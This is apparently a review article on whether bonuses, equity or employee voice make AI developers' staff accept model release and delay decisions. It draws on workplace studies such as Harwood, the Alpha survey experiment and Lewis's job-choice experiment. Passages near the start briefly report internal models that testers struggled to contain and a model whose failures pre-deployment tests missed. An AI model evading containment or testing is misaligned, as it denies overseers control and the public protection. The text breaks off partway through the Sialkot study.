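# Employee voice, financial reward and how AI developers' staff respond to safety-relevant deployment decisions

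## What it means for staff to accept a release decision

Employee voice is any means by which staff can influence a decision or object to it, from a suggestion box to a vote. Financial reward is pay that depends on a change at work or on the company's success, in the form of a bonus, a raise or equity (shares, options and similar claims on the company's value). For decades, researchers have studied which of the two makes workers more willing to accept new technology. The question also arises at AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, where staff have to live with decisions to release, restrict or delay models that some of them consider dangerous. These staff differ from the workers in most of the research because many hold large equity stakes, rivals compete to hire them, and the harm they fear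 would fall mostly on people outside the company. No known study directly tests how reward and voice affect them, so most claims about these effects are inferences from other workplaces.

In the typical case, a model is ready, some of the staff think it is unsafe, and management wants everyone to go along. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported in November that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their employers could safely release their strongest internal models. More than two dozen sources described models that testers struggled to contain and an argument over whether to keep future models for internal use or stop training new ones. Some feared that executives would choose profit over safety. OpenAI responded that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic said that it might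 hold back "even when it costs us".

The sources were anonymous and nobody counted how many staff were worried, so "many" could mean a tenth of the staff or most of them. The worry clearly exists, though. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that concern about catastrophic or existential risk exists even "within our organization".

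### Attitude, going along and agreement

If management releases a model and nobody resigns, whether the staff have accepted the decision depends on what acceptance means. It can mean a favourable attitude to the decision, which a survey can measure on a seven-point scale. It can mean compliance, as when an engineer finishes the launch work, stays in the job and doesn't call a journalist. Or it can mean real agreement, where an employee who knows the relevant facts and could refuse without serious penalty judges the decision right.

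Staff can easily go along with a release decision without agreeing with it. In spring 2024, the Sun Journal reported, members of OpenAI's safety team felt pressure to speed through a new testing protocol for catastrophic harms so that the model GPT-4 Omni could meet a May launch date. The company had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began. The model came out in May, so the staff did go along. But the three people behind the account would speak only anonymously, for fear of retaliation, which suggests they didn't agree with the decision. An employee can also agree that a delay is right and still hate it.

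Agreement is hard to observe, so most studies measure attitudes or conduct, and a result about any one of the three is weak evidence about the others. A bonus may raise survey scores without changing how staff judge the risk. Low turnover is also weak evidence of agreement at a company where staff would lose a lot of equity by leaving before it vests, meaning before they own it under the schedule in their contract.

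### Releasing and holding back

A release decision is a decision to deploy a model to the public, to selected customers or inside the company. Internal use counts as release because a model can also do damage from inside the company. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." A holding-back decision delays, restricts or cancels a release or a training run for safety reasons.

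OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one such internal decision to hold a model back. During limited use by staff, a model trained for long-running tasks failed in ways that the company's pre-deployment tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new tests. The following month it paused parts of its work on Astra, then its latest model, but promised to release it eventually. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), the Astra pause may have been the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber risk.

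Research on workplace technology deals almost entirely with adoption. The machine arrives, and the workers take to it or they don't. Acceptance therefore points in one direction, towards more technology. At an AI developer staff may have to accept a release or accept a delay, and equity gives them opposite reasons in the two cases. Write *s* for the fraction of the company an employee owns, V(release) for the company's value if it ships the model now, and V(hold) for its value if it waits. The employee's money at stake is then

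*s* × [V(release) − V(hold)].

An employee with $3 million in equity who expects a delay to reduce the company's value by 5% would expect to lose $150,000 (the figures are only for illustration). That expected loss is equally a reason to accept the release and to resist the delay.

Equity can also give employees a financial reason to want a release held back, if they expect it to ruin the company. But that reason covers only harm that comes back to the company, through lawsuits, lost customers or new regulation. Shareholders can lose no more than the value of their shares, however large the damage to everyone else. Nolan quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that a catastrophic AI incident might exceed what any single insurer, and potentially the whole insurance industry, could cover. Equity is therefore a poor stand-in for concern about safety for the harms that worry staff most.

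A finding that reward raises acceptance would be ambiguous for safety even if it applied fully to AI developers' staff. Releases would go more smoothly, but staff would also put up more resistance to a delay that cost them money, unless the company compensated them.

### Degrees of voice

Voice comes in degrees, and much confusion in this area comes from treating a briefing and a veto as the same thing.

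| Degree of voice | What staff can do | In a release decision |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Learn of the plan before it takes effect | Staff see the test results and the proposed date |
| Consultation | Give their views, while management keeps the decision | Safety staff submit objections, and executives decide |
| Joint decision | Bargain over the plan, so that neither side decides alone | Staff representatives and executives settle the terms of release |
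| Veto | Stop the plan | A staff body can block the release |

Codetermination gives worker representatives legal rights over a decision, such as board seats or a veto. Information alone gives workers little influence, but everything further down the table depends on it.

*Worker Participation in Technological Change* (Howard and Schneider, 1987) compares a scheme in the American telephone industry with one in Norway. The American scheme, created by a 1980 contract between the Bell telephone companies and their unions, set up joint committees where unions could discuss major technological changes in advance, and promised six months' notice. The unions had no right to take part in design or testing, and the committees could not make binding agreements. A 1983 Harvard Business School study by Schneider and a colleague found that nearly two-thirds of the committees had never met in three years.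 More than half of the union members who responded said management regularly failed to give the promised notice. Three-quarters of the union participants said discussion had never changed the design of a system or how the company introduced it.

Agreements that began in 1975 gave Norwegian unions joint decision-making over new systems. Unions could see company information about the systems and bargain over the plans. They could also elect a representative for technology and hire outside consultants at the company's expense.

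When the Norwegian post office automated its counters, the union won places on the project for two experienced members, but they soon became absorbed in technical detail and, in their word, "hostage" to the technology. Two research teams, made up of sixteen postal employees with no formal status, had more influence on the design. Over fifteen months, the teams worked out what kind of jobs they wanted and tested the specifications against that. For example, they proposed putting optical readers in each local office instead of creating central data-entry jobs, which they expected to be monotonous. Howard and Schneider attribute the teams' influence to union backing and to the teams becoming the resident experts. They think that informal influence generally tends to give way once interests conflict unless formal rights support it, and that those rights go unused unless people practise them.

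This evidence is useful for identifying mechanisms but poor for estimating the size of their effects. The Bell figures are committee members' own reports, unpublished at the time, and the Norwegian cases come largely from interviews and internal papers. Neither has a comparison group. AI staff are also probably in a stronger position than Bell's union officials, most of whom did not understand the new systems as the engineers did, because the people who object at an AI developer have often run the tests themselves.

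Staff may have a say in how a company uses a technology but not in whether it uses it. AT&T's office in Tempe, Arizona, gave its workers an unusually large say in how it used technology. A joint committee helped plan the office, and about 120 employees scheduled and did their work without first-line supervisors, saving an estimated $250,000 in supervisors' salaries alone. In November 1985, headquarters decided for economic reasons to merge the office with one elsewhere. The office closed despite objections from the committee and the union.

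A safety researcher who picks the tests, designs the safeguards and proposes a staged rollout is in a similar position. The researcher has a say in how a model is released, but has a say in whether it is released only if executives must wait when a test fails. Whether they must is probably the most useful thing to ask about any developer's internal safety process, and a developer can list many committees and review steps without answering it.

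Anthropic's employees may grow rich on its ordinary shares and still have little formal power over whether it releases a model, even though shares often carry votes. According to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its stock market listing, a company of the co-founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the vote on matters that go to stockholders generally. An independent trust generally chooses a majority of the board. Employees other than the founders receive a special class of stock that votes "only on certain limited matters" and carries no economic rights.

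Even if staff had a full veto over a release, the people it might harm would not. Howard and Schneider noticed the same gap, and thought regulation had to be part of the answer because a technology's effects often reach far beyond the firm that bargains over it. AI staff who object on behalf of the public are unelected volunteers, and their interests may differ from the public's.

### What the theories predict

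The simplest theory is that people accept decisions out of self-interest, when those decisions benefit them. For AI staff, it predicts that larger financial holdings make releases easier to accept and delays harder, and that voice matters only so far as it changes the result. Some evidence fits this theory, such as survey experiments in which a bonus changed workers' attitudes but having a say did not. Self-interest also covers reputation, friendships at work and, for those who think a model could cause a global catastrophe, their own survival. But a single employee's objection changes the odds of catastrophe very little, while the damage to that employee's career can be immediate. Self-interest on its own would therefore produce fewer objections than the staff as a group would want.

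Procedural fairness theory starts instead from the observation that people care how an authority reached a decision as well as what they got from it, and that they accept a bad outcome more readily if someone heard them first. In 1990, Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested whether people value a hearing only for the influence it gives them. They gave students a task for which the experimenter set a work goal. Some students could state their views before the goal was set, some only afterwards, when they could no longer influence it, and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand rated the procedure fairest, but those who spoke afterwards still rated it fairer than those who never spoke. People seem to value being heard for its own sake, perhaps because it signals respect, as well as for the influence it gives them.

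This predicts that consulting employees about a release decision could raise acceptance even when it has no chance of changing the outcome. The effect may not apply very widely, though, because little is at stake in a student's work goal. An employee who expects a release to seriously harm strangers has less reason to be satisfied with only being consulted.

*An integrative framework* (Brockner and Wiesenfeld, 1996) summarises earlier studies as showing that the fairness of an outcome has more effect on people's satisfaction with it, while the fairness of the process has more effect on how they judge the institution. A well-run consultation might therefore leave safety staff trusting their executives but still convinced that the release is a mistake, and a survey measuring only trust would miss that disagreement.

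Giving staff a hearing can also backfire. Robert Folger's experiments in the late 1970s helped establish that voice makes people more content with a poor outcome, but he also described the opposite, which he called the frustration effect. People who speak up and get a bad result anyway can end up angrier than people whom nobody asked, particularly when others confirm that the result was unfair. Expectations plausibly play a part, since Hildreth, Moore and Blader found in 2014 that having a voice makes people expect to get what they want. The conditions for frustration look common at AI developers. Colleagues discuss decisions with each other, staff can often judge the technical case themselves, and they can easily tell that an invitation to comment is a formality when it arrives after the launch date is fixed. People who reach that conclusion also have little reason to speak next time.

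Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) describes two ways people respond when their organisation gets worse. They can leave, which he calls exit, or try to change it from within, which he calls voice. Loyalty, an attachment to the organisation, makes people less likely to leave and gives voice time to work. The option of exit can strengthen voice, because managers listen more to people who could leave. But when leaving is easy, people may not bother to argue, and those who care most about quality are often the first to go, which leaves the organisation with fewer critics.

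AI staff fit this scheme awkwardly, because offers from rivals make their threat to leave credible while unvested equity makes leaving expensive. Hirschman also saw that nobody can fully exit from a public evil. A researcher who resigns over a dangerous model remains exposed to it, as does everyone else. This gives people a respectable reason to stay and argue, but Hirschman was wary of it. Writing about American officials who doubted the Vietnam War, he described how a government can domesticate its dissenters by giving them a recognised role as the in-house sceptic. Colleagues discount what they say in advance, and the dissenters put off resigning in the hope of preventing something worse. A safety team could end up in that role without anyone intending it.

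The last theory is crowding-out, the idea that payment can weaken a moral motive. Richard Titmuss made the argument about blood donation in 1970, and the economist Bruno Frey later developed it into a general account. In a simplified version, a person's willingness to do something is *W* = *b·r* + *m*(*r*), where *r* is the reward, *b* is the ordinary pull of money and *m* is the moral motive, which may depend on the reward. Raising the reward changes willingness at the rate *b* + *m′*(*r*). If the moral motive shrinks faster than *b·r* grows, this rate is negative and a larger payment makes the person less willing. Payment might have this effect because it turns a duty into a transaction, or because people take the offer as a sign that something is wrong.

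Under the theory, reward could make AI staff more or less accepting of a release, depending on what their moral motive supports. Someone who goes along with a risky release out of belief in the company's mission may balk at a special bonus for it, which looks like hush money. Research on risky facilities has found reversals of this kind. If an employee objects out of conscience, the same process works the other way. Payment recasts a question of public safety as a business matter, and the objection fades. The form of payment probably matters too. Equity granted when an employee joined, years before anyone had heard of the disputed model, looks much less like a bribe than a bonus in launch week. It would therefore be less likely to offend, and also harder for the employee to notice as an influence.

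### Acceptance and a sound decision

These theories are about how to get acceptance or why it fails, not whether the decision is right. If an objection is correct, a company that overcomes it with money or a reassuring meeting makes things worse, even as its survey scores improve.

Part of the loss is information, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose one model in ten is unsafe, and staff object to 80% of the unsafe models and, mistakenly, to 20% of the safe ones. If nobody objects to a model, the chance that it is unsafe falls to about 2.7%, so silence is reassuring. Now suppose that generous rewards halve both rates of objection, to 40% and 10%. An objection still implies a 31% chance that the model is unsafe, the same as before. But when nobody objects, the chance is now 6.9%, and six in ten unsafe models go through without an objection, up from two in ten. Executives who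 don't know that the rewards had this effect will still assume that a model nobody objects to has a 2.7% chance of being unsafe.

However, a company cannot act if every decision stays open. Staff also disagree among themselves. Some of the insiders who spoke to Mills think the control problems are fixable, while others want training to stop altogether. No decision could satisfy both, so waiting for general agreement would give a veto to whoever is most opposed. Delay also harms people who would have benefited from the model, and it may harm safety if a less careful rival releases one first. Howard and Schneider, who favoured strong participation, acknowledged that it has costs and that firms under heavy competitive pressure find them hard to bear. At Viking Askim, a Norwegian maker of tyres and rubber boots with one of the country's earliest local technology agreements, both management and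 union neglected participation once foreign competition threatened jobs. AI developers are growing fast, but their managers feel at least as much pressure from rivals.

Giving staff a strong voice does not necessarily lead to more caution. Staff who can reopen a decision to release a model can presumably also reopen a decision to delay one, and those with a lot of equity would have a reason to try. If staff voted on whether to hold back a profitable model, they might well choose to release it.

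Staff can accept a release decision without agreeing with it. A company can hear objections before it decides, then expect people to do their jobs without pretending they were persuaded. It keeps the objections on file and reopens the question if there is new evidence, but not if someone only repeats the old argument. This keeps warnings coming without taking up too much time. It works best where the company can reverse a mistake, for example by withdrawing a model that runs on its own servers. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, anyone may have a copy, so the developer can't recall the model if an objection proves right a month later.

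## Survey experiments comparing a bonus with a say

In a survey experiment, researchers randomly give respondents different versions of a description, so that differences in the answers show the effect of the wording. This avoids a problem with comparing real workplaces, where an employer that pays bonuses may differ in many other ways from one that consults its staff. *Automation from the Worker's Perspective* (Armstrong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports the only known survey experiment that directly compares a bonus with a say in how an employer uses a new technology. Promising workers a bonus made them slightly more positive about the technology, but promising them a say did not.

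### An invented technology called Alpha

The polling company Ipsos surveyed more than 9,000 workers in January 2024. Slightly over half were American, and the rest came from Australia, Japan and six European countries. Amazon, which has an interest in how workers respond to automation, sponsored the survey. The researchers, all at MIT, designed the questions themselves and state that they worked independently.

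Every respondent read that their employer was about to introduce a technology, which the researchers call Alpha, that would supposedly help them do their core work faster and more reliably. They then saw four comments from colleagues on an internal message board. One colleague worried about job cuts, another thought the company might grow and hire, a third claimed to know the job better than management did, and the last would welcome a tool that automated only the 20% of the work they hated. The employer then gave a reply that depended on the respondent's group.

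| Group | What respondents read | Average score | Difference from control (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | The employer already has a rollout plan and will release more details | 3.20 | – |
| Voice | The employer wants feedback on how best to integrate the technology and will build it into the plan | 3.17 | −0.03 (0.02) |
| Bonus | Employees who use the technology to become more efficient can earn a higher bonus | 3.25 | +0.05 (0.02) |

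The score is the average of five answers about how Alpha would affect the respondent's own job, each on a scale from 1 (negative) to 5 (positive), with 3 as neutral. The bonus effect is statistically significant but very small. The bonus raised the average score by 0.05 points, or about 0.07 standard deviations, given a standard deviation of about 0.76. The average would rise by the same amount if one respondent in four raised one of the five answers by one point.

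The study was large enough to detect all but a very small benefit from voice. The 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from about −0.07 to +0.01, which allows for a slight negative effect but almost no positive one. When Armstrong and colleagues controlled for respondents' characteristics, the estimate stayed at −0.03 and came close to statistical significance. This weakly suggests that the invitation to comment made people more wary, perhaps by prompting them to think about what could go wrong.

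A significant result for the bonus and an insignificant one for voice don't by themselves show that the two effects differ. The paper doesn't report a direct comparison, but its figures allow a rough calculation of one. The control group's average cancels out, leaving a gap between the bonus and voice groups of

0.05 − (−0.03) = 0.08.

With about 3,000 people in each group and a standard deviation near 0.75, the standard error of that gap is

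√(0.75²/3000 + 0.75²/3000) ≈ 0.02.

The bonus did better than the promise of input by about a tenth of a standard deviation. The gap is about four times its standard error, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.04 to 0.12. These estimates are approximate because of rounding and the survey's weighting, but the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

### What the bonus changed

One of the five questions was about pay. Someone who has just read that a technology comes with a bonus will naturally expect it to do more for their pay, which hardly shows that their opinion of the technology has changed. A rise of a quarter of a point on that question alone would be enough to produce the whole effect.

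Pay can't fully explain the bonus's effect, though, because the bonus also made respondents more optimistic about job security. Based on the paper's coefficients, the share who expected Alpha to make their job more secure was about 27% in the control group and 29–30% in the bonus group. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that workers may see a bonus as a sign of a healthy, growing company willing to invest in them. Alternatively, workers may believe that the incentive will improve their performance and make them harder to dismiss.

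A simpler explanation is that part of the bonus effect may be reassurance about keeping the job. A respondent who reads "if you can use this technology to become more efficient" learns that the employer expects them to be there using it. The control text leaves open whether Alpha will assist workers or replace them, and replacement was the first fear on the message board. An employer could perhaps get this part of the effect without paying a bonus, by promising not to cut jobs. The experiment had no group that received such a promise without the money.

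The bonus was also an ordinary performance bonus. Its amount was unspecified, it depended on efficiency, and workers could miss out on it. They might have reacted quite differently to a payment for dropping an objection.

### Why the promise of input had no effect

Armstrong and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that the treatment was too weak. Respondents merely read on a screen that they could give feedback, and they may have thought it would make little difference. The promise was fairly explicit. It ran to three sentences and said that managers would collect feedback from each worker individually. But workers have good reason to discount such promises, as the Bell telephone companies' joint committees showed. Milanez reports an experiment with a much stronger treatment, in which three German firms actually consulted their workers.

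The control group's scenario also gave staff some voice. It described a message board where they could address managers and an employer who thanked them for their comments. But it also said that the employer already had a plan, which neither of the other groups was told. That should have made the offer of input look better by comparison, but the offer still had no positive effect.

The second explanation is that only a small subset of workers care about having input. Armstrong and colleagues point out that more workers rated pay, and safety and comfort, as important to enjoying their work than rated control over what they do and when. The figures don't support the explanation very well, because among Americans 57% rated control as important, against 60% for safety and comfort and 70% for pay. Control over one's own work is also not quite the same as input into a company's plans.

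In support of the first explanation, Armstrong and colleagues note that workers who felt valued by their employer were more positive about automation. In the model covering all nine countries, these workers scored 0.09 points higher than others after adjusting for job satisfaction and many other factors, nearly twice the effect of the bonus. If feeling valued partly reflects having one's opinions taken seriously, having a real say might make workers more positive about automation, even though the promise of a say didn't.

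But this correlation has several other possible causes. Employers who value their staff may also choose better technology, and cheerful people may give high ratings to everything. Workers also reported whether their employers often gave them more control over what they did and when, which is closer to having a say. Those who said yes were no more positive about automation overall and were more pessimistic about its effect on their job security. Workers whose employers often paid performance bonuses weren't noticeably more positive either. The correlations therefore don't show whether pay or voice matters more in real workplaces.

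A more basic problem is that the experiment used the wrong measures to detect an effect of voice. If procedural fairness theory is right, a hearing mainly affects how people see the process and the institution. Respondents in the voice group may have thought better of their employer, or found its decision fairer, while expecting the same consequences from Alpha. None of the five questions would have detected that. Questions about personal consequences also favour the bonus, which is itself a personal consequence.

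### What workers would pay for a say

People can value having a say even if it doesn't change their view of a technology. *Worker Voice, Surveillance, and Remote Work* (Lewis, 2023) measured how much of their wages workers would give up for a say. An employment centre in Holyoke, Massachusetts, emailed nearly 85,000 current and former clients, and 2,614 took part. Each chose up to nine times between two hypothetical jobs that matched their current one, except that the wage and five other features varied at random.

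Three of the features were forms of voice: a union that bargains with the employer, a "proactive" human resources department that runs surveys and workshops to hear employees' suggestions, and a management-led employee resource group where staff and managers share ideas for company policy. The other two were remote work and close digital surveillance.

Lewis's main model estimates the probability that someone chooses job A over job B:

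P(A) = α + Σ βₖ(xₖᴬ − xₖᴮ) + γ(ln wᴬ − ln wᴮ).

Here *x*ₖ is 1 if a job has feature *k* and 0 if it doesn't, and *w* is the wage. The coefficient βₖ measures how much the feature attracts people, and γ measures how much higher pay does. Their ratio, βₖ/γ, is the value of the feature as a share of wages. For example, if a union raised the chance of choosing a job by 3 percentage points, and each extra 1% of pay raised it by 1 point, the union would be worth about 3% of wages.

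On average, respondents would give up about 3% of wages for a union, 4% for proactive HR and 5% for an employee resource group. For a full-time worker on the sample's median wage of $26 an hour, 5% is about $2,700 a year. These amounts reflect more than the wish to be heard. The survey described the union as seeking fair pay, so some respondents presumably valued it partly for the prospect of a raise.

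Respondents also disagreed sharply about unions, which the average doesn't show. Managers would have needed about 3% more pay to accept a job with a union, while other employees would have given up about 4% of their pay to have one. Opinions varied much less about the two channels that management runs. If valuations are normally distributed, as Lewis assumes in a second model, the estimates imply that between three-quarters and four-fifths of respondents put a positive value on each channel. This is further reason to doubt that only a few workers care about having input.

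Lewis's experiment also comes close to testing whether voice makes an unwelcome technology easier to accept. Respondents disliked digital surveillance as much as a 16% pay cut. Surveillance here meant audio, video, GPS and software tracking, including of conversations with co-workers. Proactive HR reduced that penalty by only about 1.4 percentage points, and in the second model the reduction was not clearly different from zero. Neither a union nor an employee resource group made a detectable difference. Workers wanted a voice, but having one barely changed their view of surveillance. This fits the Alpha result, although nothing in the job descriptions indicated that HR or a union could get the surveillance removed.

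About 3% of the people who received the email took part, and they were older, more often female and more likely to have a postgraduate degree than the Massachusetts population. Lewis's main conclusions held after reweighting the sample to resemble the state. When two jobs happened to differ only in pay, 85% of respondents picked the better-paid one, so most were paying attention. The jobs were hypothetical, though, and it is easier to give up hypothetical pay than real pay.

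Other studies suggest that the desire for voice isn't unique to Holyoke. In *How U.S. Workers Think About Workplace Democracy*, Hertel-Fernandez, Kimball and Kochan ran a similar experiment on a nationally representative sample of more than 4,000 employees. Lewis cites their estimate that workers would give up 5–10% of wages for a union with collective bargaining. In another national experiment, *What Do Americans Want from Private Government*, respondents preferred democratically run firms, and most still supported workplace democracy after reading about its costs.

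### Later experiments on AI at work

No known survey experiment from 2025 or 2026 replicates the Alpha result comparing a bonus with a say. *Opinion Monitor Artificial Intelligence. Shaping the Use of AI in the Workplace* (Lünich, Keller and colleagues, 2026) is the most informative of several newer studies on related questions. In May 2026, roughly 2,800 German employees were asked to choose between AI systems with different features. Their choices depended most on whether they could decide for themselves when to use the system, and they clearly rejected mandatory use. Workload and training also mattered, while output quality, monitoring and effects on social contact mattered less.

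The features Lünich and colleagues report don't include pay or consultation, so the study can't rank the two. It does suggest that workers care less about the form of voice offered in the Alpha experiment than about the freedom to leave a tool unused. Alpha's voice group could comment on how to introduce the technology but wasn't offered the right to refuse it. That right is closer to a personal veto, and a much bigger concession than a request for feedback. A future experiment could give one group the freedom not to use a tool, another a bonus and a third both.

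In *Labor as Capital*, Cullen, Li and Li (2025) studied how workers respond to learning that a technology may be used against them. They showed 1,039 American workers a video about what AI can do at work. One version added that employers can train such systems on data from monitoring their staff. Workers who saw this version were less willing to document their work or share what they knew, and 10% more likely to accept a pay cut for a ban on monitoring. When asked about possible remedies, 70% favoured a right to negotiate over their own work data and sell it, which combines a payment with a power to refuse.

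Cullen and colleagues then used a mathematical model to argue that this popular remedy could leave workers worse off. Workers who can sell their data have no reason to hold back what they know, but each sale improves the AI system and so weakens everyone else's bargaining position. If any one worker's data is enough to train the system, a single refusal achieves nothing, and the firm can pay each worker little. Workers do better in the model if they own the data collectively, because the firm then needs their joint agreement to get any of it. The model leaves out conflicts within the group, and the paper is a preliminary draft, but the mechanism is plausible. Individual payments can secure each person's cooperation with something that harms the others, in which case workers' willingness to sell is poor evidence that they are content as a group.

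Little of the forthcoming evidence will test pay against voice. Ehrgott, Hottenrott and Lergetporer (2025), in *Determinants of AI Adoption among Workers and Firms*, registered an experiment in which 8,000 German workers and 4,000 firms would choose between AI applications. The applications vary in whether the employer or an employee initiated the project, which is a form of voice, but not in workers' pay. *Addressing the Distributional and Occupational Consequences of AI Adoption in the Workplace*, a 2026 conference paper, describes experiments with 6,000 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, but they concern policies for dealing with the effects of AI at work. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Worker Voice and AI Adoption*, a project due to run until 2028, will use company records and employer surveys instead of randomised descriptions.

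### From a tool to a release decision

At AI developers, the Alpha result applies most naturally to new models that staff use in their own work. An engineer whose employer introduces a coding agent is in a similar position to a respondent reading about Alpha. A bonus for using the agent well might make the engineer slightly more positive about it, but a request for feedback might not.

The experiment is much weaker evidence about how staff would respond to a release they think could endanger other people. It measured only the part of a favourable attitude that concerns the respondent's own job. Respondents were not asked whether the employer was right to introduce Alpha, whether it might harm anyone outside the company, or whether they would go along with it.

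The size of the effect can't be scaled up to an equity stake worth millions either, because the bonus had no stated amount. Alpha's bonus also went to individuals who used the technology productively, whereas equity gains value with the company whether or not a particular employee helps with the release.

The weak result for voice is just as hard to apply to AI developers' staff. Respondents could comment on how their employer introduced Alpha but not on whether it should, and most had no special knowledge of the technology. No survey experiment described here offered workers a say in whether to go ahead with something that could harm the public.

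## Experiments in factories, offices and laboratories

Workers in the Alpha experiment read about a change and predicted how it would affect them. In field experiments, researchers change something in a real workplace and then record how much people produce, whether they use a new method and whether they quit. These data show whether workers go along with a change, but not whether they agree with it.

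### The pyjama factory

The study that made participation famous took place in 1947 at the Harwood Manufacturing Corporation's pyjama factory in Marion, Virginia. Alfred Marrow, who ran the company, had studied under the psychologist Kurt Lewin, and Lewin's students used the factory to test whether democratic leadership was more efficient than giving orders. Harwood often changed its workers' jobs, and each time output fell and some workers quit. Lester Coch, the personnel manager, and the psychologist John French investigated why and published their results as *Overcoming Resistance to Change* (1948). Burnes (2015) points out in *Understanding Resistance to Change* that Coch and French attributed resistance to the circumstances of a change, not to the individual worker.

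The experiment involved 46 workers in four groups. Managers altered each group's job and set a new piece rate, the amount a worker earns per item. The control group, 18 pressers, now had to stack finished pyjamas in a box instead of on a flat piece of cardboard. Managers told them that competition made the new job and rate necessary, and then took questions. Thirteen folders heard a fuller explanation and chose representatives to help design the job and set the rate. In the last two groups, of eight and seven workers, everyone helped design the job and set the rate. To make the case for cutting costs, managers showed the folders and the last two groups two garments, one of which had sold a year earlier for twice the price of the other.

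| Group | Say in the change | Output afterwards | Quits in 40 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 pressers | Could ask questions | Fell and barely recovered | 3 |
| 13 folders | Through representatives | Back to the standard rate in about two weeks | 0 |
| 15 workers in two groups | Everyone took part | Recovered within days, then rose to about 14% above the old level | 0 |

Three quits are too few to prove much. If chance alone had decided which three of the 46 workers left, all three would have been pressers about 5% of the time. The difference in output is stronger evidence, and so is a later trial with some of the same workers. Managers broke up the pressers' group after 32 days. Two and a half months later, Coch and French brought 13 of them back together for another new job and let everyone take part, and they quickly reached the expected rate. The same people had behaved differently under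 different treatment, which makes it harder to attribute the first result to their personalities.

### The dispute over Harwood

Under piece rates, changing a job also changes its pay. In a 1981 critique of the study, Bartlem and Locke argued that piece rates and training could explain the result. Workers who helped set a rate had better reason to think it fair, and those who helped design a job learned it in the process. The pressers had a rate imposed on them, and workers who think a rate is too low have a reason to work slowly, since slow work supports their case for raising it. The pressers filed grievances over the rate, but Coch and French checked it and found it slightly generous, so the problem may have been distrust more than money. *The Ideas of Frederick W. Taylor* (Locke, 1980) observes that workers are most likely to resist having their jobs timed when they distrust management,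 and that managers often earn this distrust by cutting rates.

The groups' new jobs also differed. Coch and French themselves reported that the pressers' new job took longer per dozen garments than the old one, while the two groups with full participation got a job that took less time. The pressers were also not a typical group. Desmond and Wilson (2018), in *Democracy and worker representation in the management of change*, note that Lewin had already described them as holding output down to 50 units a day and turning against a colleague who produced more. That colleague reached 92 units a day after the group broke up.

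Desmond and Wilson also recover the union's side, which most retellings leave out. In 1946 the workers voted to join the International Ladies Garment Workers' Union, and an agreement signed on the last day of that year authorised it to negotiate their piece rates. About six months later, managers changed the rates as part of the experiment. William Gomberg, who headed the union's engineering section, wrote in 1966 that the union hadn't known about the experiment. Marrow thought this improbable but conceded that the company had made no announcement. Gomberg also linked a walkout at the factory to anger over the experiments, while Marrow linked it to a quarrel inside the union. In an early draft of their paper, Coch and French described the workers as having a strong union. In the published version, they mention the union only once, in connection with a dispute over seniority.

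Workers at Harwood had just chosen one form of voice when management offered them another that it had designed itself. The participating groups could help decide how to do the new job, but Desmond and Wilson find no sign that the groups could have chosen a lower production target. Even if participation caused the higher output, it is unclear whether the workers agreed with the change or only had more influence over how it happened.

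The Norwegian replication also weakens the case for participation. French, Joachim Israel and Dagfinn Ås (1960) gave some groups at a footwear factory more say over how they organised their work, and found no difference in output between these groups and the rest. Some attitudes improved, mainly among workers who thought it legitimate to take part. The decisions open to the groups may have had too little to do with output. Norwegian workers may also have expected their union to speak for them, so that direct participation offered them less than it offered workers in Virginia. This time the union knew about the experiment from the start. Desmond and Wilson suggest that the later replications got much less attention than Harwood because they supported the theory less.

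### Money and participation across many studies

In 1980, Locke and four colleagues reviewed workplace studies of four ways to improve performance: money, goal setting, participation and job redesign (making work more varied or responsible). *A New Look at Work Motivation* (Locke, 1982) gives most of the results. Individual incentive pay raised performance by a median of 30%, and group plans raised it by 15–20%. Setting specific, challenging goals raised it by about 16%, and participation raised it by 0.5%. Later accounts of the review put the gain from job redesign at 9–17%.

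These figures measure output, not attitudes, so they can't show which method made workers more content with a change or more convinced by it. The comparison also favours money, because companies tend to offer incentive pay where it is likely to work. Locke says that the payment has to be large enough, usually at least 5–10% of earnings, and that the company has to be able to measure performance. He adds that employees must understand the scheme, control the result and not lose by working harder, for example because management responds by cutting the rate. Sewing and pressing can meet all of these conditions, but judging whether a model is safe to release meets few of them, since good judgements can't be counted as finished garments can.

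The results behind the participation figure also vary a lot. When Locke combined field and laboratory studies, participation was no more likely to raise performance than to lower it. He thinks most employees will accept goals that someone else sets, provided the goals are reasonable and the supervisor is supportive. That seems plausible for a production target, which most workers have no moral reason to refuse.

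The correlation between participation and behaviour also depends on how researchers measure them. Reviews cited by Wu and Paluck (2022), in *Having a voice in your group*, found an average correlation of 0.39 when both measures came only from workers' own reports, but 0.12 when researchers used several methods. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, which here falls from about 15% to just over 1%. Self-reports may inflate the correlation because people who like their workplace report both more say and better work. Researchers largely agree that participation improves morale, so the near-zero figure for output doesn't mean that workers are indifferent to participation.

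### The football makers of Sialkot

Locke's review shows that money can make people work harder, but a worker may resist a new method because it pays less. Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues (2017), in *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*, found this resistance among football makers in Sialkot, Pakistan. Their study provides the clearest known case of pay removing a cause of resistance.

A traditional football has 20 hexagons and 12 pentagons, which workers cut from sheets of artificial leather. Hexagons fit together neatly, but pentagons leave gaps. The researchers designed a new die (the metal tool that stamps out the panels) that packed the pentagons more tightly and wasted less material. They estimated that it would cut total costs by roughly 1%, a useful amount in an industry with profit margins of around 8%.

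Researchers gave a cutting die to 35 randomly chosen football manufacturers. Nearly all of them stood to gain from it, but after 15 months only a few were using it. *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network specialising in randomised trials, reports that worker and manager ability, firm size and football quality did not explain the difference.

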